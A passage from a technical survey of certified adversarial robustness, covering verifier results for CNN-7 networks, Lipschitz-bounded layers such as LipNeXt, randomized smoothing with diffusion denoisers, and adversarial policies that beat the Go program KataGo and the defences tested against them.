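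| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, widening the network raises ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points but lowers certified accuracy by 5.8. The wide network could still be more robust, because it has more than twice as many timeouts and its range of possible robust accuracy contains the standard network's entire range. If the same share of timeouts were robust in both networks, the wide one would have higher robust accuracy whenever that share exceeded 74%.

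The verifier found harmful changes for 10.9% of images that the standard network otherwise classifies correctly, and for 10.8% with the wide network. These figures are shares of all test images, calculated by subtracting the upper end of each range from ordinary accuracy. By this measure, the wide network is no easier to attack. Most of its deficit in certified accuracy comes from proofs that did not finish, though some of those images may have harmful changes that nobody has found.

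The other two pairs also have overlapping ranges but are easier to interpret. At 8/255, the standard network has 89 more proofs, and the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts. The wide network could match it only if its 132 timeouts included at least 89 more robust images than the standard network's 134, so the standard network is probably slightly more robust. On TinyImageNet, the wide network has 54 more proofs and also more timeouts, so it is more robust if a similar share of each network's timeouts are robust. The effect of extra width therefore varies between pairs, even in sign.

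It is also unclear whether width caused these differences. A smaller α would raise ordinary accuracy and could leave more proofs unfinished, just as greater width appears to do at 2/255. The comparison isolates the effect of width only if the other training settings suited both networks equally well. With only one trained network for each case, we also cannot tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

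More computing time would settle some of the open cases, but it would take a lot. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 alone took about 17 days of running time. Kaulen selected 60 problems from the six networks, including some of these timeouts, as a test for better verifiers. He argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because developers gain little from a more robust network if proving its robustness takes more computing time than they have.

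### Ten training runs of the same network

The result of training depends partly on a random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small four-layer network on MNIST, changing only the seed. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes on each of the same 100 test images.

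| ε | Average certified share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The most and least provable networks were as much as 83 points apart. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences, as its standard deviation was only 0.057 points, partly because every run stopped at the same threshold.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST, the networks with many proofs on one half had many on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the differences come from the networks rather than the choice of images. When they repeated the experiment with pictures of the surface of Mars, some of which show frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε, and the correlation between the halves fell as low as 0.31. Choosing the network with the most proofs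 on one set of images may therefore bring little benefit on another.

The extreme spread on MNIST is partly due to the ε values Le and Cao tested. The average certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in ε. If each network has its own limit beyond which proofs begin to fail, a shift of only about 0.001 in that limit could produce a standard deviation of this size. At a much smaller or larger ε, all ten networks would have nearly the same result. Because an unfinished proof counted as a failure, the seeds may also have changed how hard the networks were to verify rather than how easy they were to attack.

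The networks in this experiment were trained normally, without attacks or bounds, and the values of ε were about 40 times smaller than the usual 0.3 for MNIST. Certified training pushes every run towards tight bounds, so it may well reduce the spread. Le and Cao point out that 11 published papers on certified robustness report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and they consider such gains unconvincing. They did not use certified training on any network, so their data don't establish this for methods that do. But the concern is reasonable for a difference as small as the 0.9 points between the two CNN-7 networks at 8/255.

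A proof about one trained network gives little information about another, even if both have the same architecture, data and training program, so developers have to verify a network again after retraining it.

### Certified and attack-tested accuracy at the same limit

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, while the record attack-tested accuracy is 73.7%, achieved by a different network. The 38-point gap therefore reflects both the difference between the networks and the difference between proving robustness and testing it with attacks.

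Weak proofs explain very little of the gap for CNN-7. The verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the certified accuracy above 36.8%. The other 37 points separate CNN-7, which is truly less robust, from the record network, whose robustness nobody has proved. The real gap may be smaller, because the record network's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

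Most of CNN-7's disadvantage is already present on ordinary images, of which it classifies 57.2% correctly, compared with 93.7% for the record network. CNN-7's accuracy falls by 20.4 points from ordinary images to the upper end of its range, and the record network's falls by 20.0 points under attack. The two losses are nearly equal in points, but CNN-7 loses a larger share of the images it originally classified correctly.

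The networks also differ in size and data, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to training on bounds. An older comparison suggests that the objective alone lowered accuracy by less. In 2018, the largest interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues had 39.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and the best published result for adversarial training under a similar attack was 47.0%. Since then, the best accuracy measured under attack has risen by about 27 points, while certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen from 32.0% to 35.5%. SortNet, a design with special layers that limit how far a change can spread, reached a certified accuracy of 40.4%.

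Weak proofs still matter indirectly, because developers sacrifice accuracy to make a proof possible. With a much better verifier, they could prove the robustness of adversarially trained networks directly and sacrifice less accuracy. The resulting rise in certified accuracy would depend on how many undiscovered errors those networks contain.

In other settings, the verifier leaves a larger gap. At ε = 2/255, the wide CNN-7's certified accuracy may understate its robustness by up to 14.3 points. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) describes an MNIST network for which one incomplete verifier proved 22% of the images robust. Trying a faster verifier first and using the slower one only on the remaining images raised this to 36% for the same network, and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. Attacks showed that the network's robust accuracy is at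 most 48%, so 12% of the images remain undecided.

The slower verifier used tighter bounds, so in principle it should have proved everything the faster one could, but its calculations often failed to converge. The network had also been trained with a bound that neither verifier used, and networks often do best with the kind of bound they were trained on. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile, that the verifier is weak, or that the two are poorly matched.

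The comparison is even less direct for ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the two losses and reached 13.3% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They cite an attack-tested accuracy of 57.7% at ε = 4/255 on full-sized images. Certified accuracy was far lower, even though each pixel could change only a quarter as much.

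## Guarantees for large networks: layers with bounded sensitivity, and voting under noise

Verifiers have proved a few properties of full-sized ImageNet classifiers, but certified training has produced only low results on ImageNet, and those used downscaled photographs. Two other methods can handle full-sized photographs because they don't analyze a network's individual units for each image. One builds the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, which bounds the whole network's sensitivity in advance. The other, randomized smoothing, works with any network and takes a vote among its predictions on noisy copies of the image. Both methods measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length.

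### A radius from the margin

Suppose a network computes one score per class and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If an attacker changes the image by a length r, the list of scores moves by a length of at most L × r. The most efficient way to overturn the answer is to lower the leading score by some amount t and raise its rival by t. The list then moves by √(t² + t²) = √2 × t, while the margin between the two scores shrinks by 2t. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × r, and the answer cannot change as long as

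r < margin / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.42. The cruder assumption that each of the two scores can move by the full L × r gives a certified radius of only 0.30. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also states a version of this theorem for other measures of length.

Computing the certificate takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division. Its usefulness depends on how tight the bound on L is, because a bound ten times too high makes the radius ten times too small.

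### Layers that preserve length

When one layer follows another, the Lipschitz constant of the pair is at most the product of their constants, but this product can be far higher than the true constant. For example, suppose one layer doubles one number and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For 20 such layers in alternation, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

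Dividing each layer's weights by 2 lowers every constant to 1, so their product is also 1. But each pair of layers now shrinks every input to a quarter of its size, and 20 layers shrink it to about a millionth. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius is as small as before.

Orthogonal layers avoid both problems. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every length. The product stays at 1 and no signal disappears, however many of these layers a network has. According to *LiST* (2026), researchers have traditionally fixed L at 1 by either rescaling the layers or making them orthogonal.

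The activation functions also need to be chosen carefully. A ReLU cannot magnify a change, but it discards all negative values. Many of these networks instead sort their units in pairs, which keeps both values. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) took the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and left the others unchanged.

They also removed the convolutions. They proved that a filter on a single channel, with opposite edges of the image joined, preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, which fell to 62.2% without the shifts and to 79.0% when all the channels were shifted.

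Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation. Most earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and derived an orthogonal one from it at every step. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by a small rotation, which they approximate with the first few terms of a series. After each pass over the data, they replace the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

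That correction matters for the guarantee because a network with 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times. If every multiplication stretched its input by 0.1%, the true constant could reach 1.10, and radii computed with L = 1 would be 10% too large. As with other proofs, a strict guarantee for the deployed program would also have to account for rounding.

### Robust on the training images only

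Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have long had disappointing accuracy, but Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that such restricted layers can fit the training data. They trained two of these networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes without randomly altering the images. Both fitted the training images robustly, and one had almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at a radius of 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

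The layers did not prevent ordinary generalisation either. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the smallest radius usually tested for these networks. The other gave 76.8% ordinary accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at that radius. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) had reported a similar trade-off for small networks with 0.4 million parameters.

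The loss has this effect because it determines when a margin is wide enough. For two classes, a margin of 0.6 gives a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁰·⁶), or 0.44, so training continues to widen it. Dividing the scores by 0.25 first raises the margin to 2.4 and lowers the loss to 0.09, so training focuses more on images that are still misclassified. At that point, the certified radius is 0.42 in both cases. As *LiST* points out, dividing the scores by a constant is equivalent to changing L.

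To measure the effect of the amount of data, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept the total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. More passes over the same images helped much less, and the gain levelled off. Adding up to a million generated images improved accuracy further, but the gains eventually faded for networks of fixed size. They expect much larger datasets to need larger networks, although capacity is not the limiting factor for the 50,000 original photographs.

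They also constructed a problem in which robust learning needs a number of examples exponential in the dimension d. It resembles the one Li and colleagues used to prove that a robust network may have to be enormous. One tiny entry reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it. The other d − 1 entries are each +1 or −1, and the labels follow no pattern across their combinations.

With d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any method can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. A larger network does not help, because the limit comes from a lack of data.

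CIFAR-10 resembles this construction to some degree. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. Removing the first 512 directions leaves only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reaches 85% accuracy. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gets 9% certified accuracy, because an attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals.

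Removing only directions 17 to 512 lowered ordinary accuracy from 94% to 86% and certified accuracy from 62% to 35%. Ordinary networks thus have an easy source of information that robust networks cannot use. This would explain why robust networks need more examples, but not how many more they need.

### Up to two billion parameters

Hu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are among the best for Lipschitz-bounded networks, and they also support the view that data is important. BRONet, from 2025, is the strongest earlier design. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three radii.

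| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Ordinary | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
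| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy by 2 points at the smallest radius and lowered it by 2.6 at the largest. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network by 6 to 11.6 points, and doubling the network's size then helped at every radius. Extra size was therefore more useful with more data, much as it is in adversarial training. The generated images also carry outside information. Prach and Lampert note that the team that produced them filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images.

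On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe this as a 3-point improvement, which is correct relative to a BRONet trained on the same data (37.6%). However, the best earlier result was 40.7%, from a BRONet with 86 million parameters trained with generated images, so LipNeXt leads by half a point with a network 23 times as large. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is clearly better than the previous 14.2%, which came from a network with 51 million parameters.

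Size helped more steadily in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes. At a depth of 32 blocks, making the network four times as wide, which multiplies its parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 blocks. Five combinations of width and depth, each with 1 billion parameters in total, scored between 28.6% and 30.0%, so the balance between width and depth mattered much less than the total number of parameters.

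### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing puts no restriction on the layers. It takes any classifier f and defines a new classifier g. For an image x, g gives the class that f would return most often if every pixel value received independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the share of noisy copies for which f returns that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its answer under every change shorter than

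R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, a majority of 84% gives a radius of 0.5, and one of 97.7% gives a radius of 1. (If the runner-up's share q is known too, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is the same when q = 1 − p.)

For two classes, the proof goes as follows.

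1. Consider a change δ of length r. It moves the whole cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ.
2. Among all classifiers with share p at x, look for the one whose share at x + δ is lowest. It returns the majority class where the moved cloud is thinnest relative to the original one.
3. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on the position along δ. The worst classifier therefore cuts the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
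4. For its share at x to be p, the boundary has to lie at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
5. After a move of length r towards the boundary, the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof holds whatever the size, layers or training of f. It also shows that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, since f might be this worst classifier.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194, while the certified radius is usually below 2.

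Smoothing, like Lipschitz-bounded layers, produces a function with bounded sensitivity. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing achieves this bound by averaging over noise instead of restricting the weights.

The base classifier still has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

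### What a sample can guarantee

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, certify the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

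If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81, so the radius is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. No image can get a larger radius from 100,000 copies, even if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. The largest possible radius grows slowly with the number of copies.

| Noisy copies | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
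| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most 10, though a particular run could produce more. A certificate is false when the radius estimated from the sample is too large, but an attacker would still have to find a harmful change within that radius.

Hu and colleagues object that even this rate is unacceptable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second objection is weak. If all copies agree, cutting α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

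A more awkward limitation is that the certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, which nobody can run. A deployed system classifies fewer noisy copies of the image and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can deliberately cause abstentions, even within the certified radius, and whether these are harmless depends on the use. For the image with a radius of 1.9 in the example above, a change of length 1.8 could reduce the majority's share to 58%. With 100 copies, a vote of 58 to 42 is not clear enough at α = 0.001, so the system would usually abstain and would rarely give a wrong answer.

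Certification also takes far more computation than prediction. With a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph and 0.15 seconds to classify one from 100 noisy copies. At 110 seconds each, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours, the figure that *RRISE* (2026) gives. Cohen and colleagues ran certification on 500 images, so their 49% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

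### Many pixels, small changes

A Euclidean radius gives a weak guarantee against an attacker who changes every pixel a little. If each of d values moves by ε, the change has length ε√d, so a radius of R covers all such changes only up to ε = R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, √150,528 is 388, so a radius of 1.9 guarantees about 0.0049 per value, or 1.25/255. The usual limit in attack tests on ImageNet is 4/255, which would require a radius of 6.1. Even with σ = 1 and 100,000 agreeing copies, smoothing certifies a radius of no more than 3.8.

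The conversion may look like a defect of Gaussian noise, but other noise does not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to every value. They proved that, for ℓₚ limits with p > 2, the largest radius anyone can certify shrinks at least as fast as

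1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

up to a constant. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same rate as Gaussian noise with the simple conversion. Noise spread uniformly over a cube does even worse, at 1/d.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit of order 1/√d to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the right class under noise. A method that gathers more information about the base classifier could avoid this limit, but one such attempt ran 100 times slower.

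However, Cohen and colleagues observed that larger versions of the same image tolerate more noise, so high resolution does not necessarily make matters worse. If a photograph grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, 16 pixels replace each old one, and averaging them divides the noise by 4. σ can then be four times as large, and so can the certified Euclidean radius. Since √d also grows fourfold, the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

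For Gaussian noise, the bound on the Euclidean radius in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) stays near 5σ whatever the dimension, although the paper, like some others, describes the radius itself as shrinking with dimension. The paper bases this on the bound's factor of 5/√d, but that factor multiplies the radius of a ball containing nearly all the noise. The ball's radius grows in proportion to σ × √d, so the two effects cancel.

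### A pretrained denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained much better certificates without training any network for robustness. They put a publicly available diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Such a model has already learned to estimate a clean image from a noisy one. For every noisy copy, the system

1. finds the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ,
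2. scales the copy by the factor that the diffusion model's training used at that stage,
3. runs the model once to estimate the clean image,
4. passes that estimate to the classifier and records its vote.

The theorem applies with the denoiser and the classifier together as the base classifier f. The certified accuracies on ImageNet are below, including results for other methods that Carlini and colleagues collected.

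| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The denoiser helps greatly at small radii, and ordinary accuracy rises to 82.8%. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but their table shows another method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test images, those two differences could be due to chance.

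The 10-point deficit at a radius of 3 is too large for that. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds content that was not in the original and sometimes produces an image of a different class. The sample of only 10,000 copies may also contribute, because with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, a radius of 3.0 allows at most 3 of them to disagree.

The improvement comes from large-scale, general-purpose training. The diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, compared with about 26 million for the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues compared some of the ingredients on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, using the same denoiser throughout.

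| Classifier | As published | After training on denoised images |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 36 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 only | 55.7% | 63.8% |
| Vision transformer, 87 million, first trained on a large image collection | 63.0% | 65.5% |

After a little extra training, the WideResNet outperformed the transformer, which had received none, so size and outside data were not essential here. The denoiser's training mattered at least as much. The transformer correctly classified 60.1% of images denoised from σ = 0.5 when the denoiser had learned to remove only that level of noise, and 72.3% when the denoiser had the standard training over a wide range of noise levels.

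For small changes, these certificates also compare well with proofs that limit the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2.3/255 per value, so the 65.5% also holds at 2/255. This is close to the 66.0% that a verifier proved for the best CNN-7 network, though each smoothing certificate has some chance of being wrong. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and smoothing falls behind. No method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison reached 40% even at a radius of 1.

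On ImageNet, a guarantee against changes of 1/255 per value requires a radius of 1.52. The best result for smoothing at a radius of 2 was 30.4%, so it certifies at least that share of full-sized photographs against these changes. This is well above the 13.3% that De Palma and colleagues reached on reduced photographs.

### Attempts to make smoothing better or faster

Later work has tried to address the denoiser's weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the lost accuracy to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, which leave the classifier with images slightly different from those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the paper claims the best results to date for changes measured by Euclidean distance.

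Running the denoiser repeatedly has had mixed results. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step gave better classifications than the usual many-step process, because the latter adds fresh noise and invents details. A deterministic process with 35 evaluations beat the single step, raising the WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73% at σ = 0.5, but it multiplies the computation for every copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) took several votes for each draw of the noise in a many-step process. In a test on 250 ImageNet images, using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy.

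*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) questions using one σ for all images. An easy image might tolerate strong noise and get a large radius, while a difficult one needs weak noise. But the theorem assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ, so if the noise level depends on the image, one must also prove that an attacker cannot change that level.

Other proposals avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the share of votes for each class, then uses a set of test cases to convert these predictions into radii that are correct with a stated probability. Such calibration assumes that new images resemble the test cases, which smoothing alone does not require.

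*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the image. It reports that certification is almost ten times as fast and accuracy far higher. For changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.1% to 81.0% as the radius grew from 0.5 to 3, while that of the best earlier method fell from 69.8% to 29.2%. Such a large improvement needs an independent check, because an approximation gives a guarantee only with a bound on its error, and a network can be far from linear over the distances that strong noise covers.

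### Where each method puts the cost

| | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | every layer must respect the bound | any classifier |
| Training | special, from the start | on noisy images, or none with a pretrained denoiser |
| Evaluations per answer | 1 | about 100 to 10,000 |
| Evaluations per certificate | 1, the same as for the answer | 10,000 to 100,000 |
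| Chance of a false certificate | none, apart from rounding | up to 0.1% per image |
| ImageNet, certified at radius 1 | 22.4% | 54.3% |

Building a Lipschitz-bounded network means giving up familiar components. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, and Hu and colleagues had to replace even ordinary convolutions. Training their 2-billion-parameter network took the equivalent of about 18 minutes per pass over ImageNet on eight recent processors. The network is trained only once, and each later answer comes with its radius without extra computation.

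Smoothing defers much of the computation until a prediction is needed. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for the denoiser and classifier on ImageNet, with images processed 32 at a time. One certificate from 10,000 noisy copies takes about four hours if that figure applies to each copy, or about eight minutes if it applies to each group of 32. Either is too slow for a vehicle's camera but could be acceptable for a medical image that a specialist will examine the next day.

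For now, smoothing achieves considerably higher certified accuracy with that computation, and on CIFAR-10 as well. With a classifier and denoiser trained only on CIFAR-10, it reached 63.8% at a radius of 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt reached 55.8% at a smaller radius of 0.42. A system that must answer thousands of requests per second, or whose users cannot accept refusals, may still have to use a network like LipNeXt and accept lower certified accuracy.

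## Go programs: retraining and a new architecture against a known weakness

Verifiers, Lipschitz bounds and smoothing all need a perturbation set that limits how far an attacker can move an input. In Go, the attacker is the opponent, who chooses every second move and can steer the game into positions unlike any in ordinary play. Requiring the program's evaluation to stay the same when one stone changes would also be wrong, because a single stone can decide who is winning. A robust Go program has to play well against every opponent, and researchers test this by training opponents to beat it.

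In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups the opponent can still capture.

### KataGo and an opponent trained to beat it

KataGo is an open-source Go program developed mainly by David Wu. It combines a convolutional network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it explores. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games.

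Self-play resembles adversarial training, since the opponent always tries to win. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far this holds for KataGo by training an adversarial policy, a program optimised only to beat one fixed opponent. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

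1. Start from a network with random weights and let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. In the adversary's search, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Whenever the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues then added a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing cannot change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

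Repeating the attack on the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. An amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it in time. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

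This cyclic attack works even against a great deal of search. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

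Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned the attack from the game records. He played without a computer's help and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have used the attack against several other leading programs.

### Measuring robustness without a perturbation set

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this known weakness. They defined robustness by three criteria instead of a perturbation set.

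- Human robustness: there is no point in a game at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a much better result.
- Robustness to training: an attacker needs a lot of computation to train an adversary that wins a given share of games.
- Robustness to search: the program quickly overcomes an adversary when it gets more visits.

The training criterion has an upper limit, because an attacker can always win half the games against a program by training a second copy of it. Winning half the time therefore never has to take more training effort than the program itself took.

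The table below compares the undefended KataGo with the defended programs. Percentages in brackets give the adversary's total training as a share of the victim's. Both totals include the training of the earlier networks from which each program was continued.

| Victim | Victim's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 2,223 (10%) | 97% | – |
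| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 (13%) | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 (9%) | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 28,296 | 7,337 (26%) | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 (467%) | – | 78% |

Wang and colleagues had put the share in the first row at 14%, because they used a lower estimate of KataGo's training.

### Training on hand-made positions

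In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way. He later added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

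Tseng and colleagues used another 1,098 GPU-days of training to produce an adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that retraining the network had narrowed the range of attacks that worked.

They also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different weakness. This "gift" attack induces KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input includes the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but quickly lost its effect above about 1,000. Wu found that older KataGo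 networks also misjudge these positions, so the retraining probably did not create the weakness.

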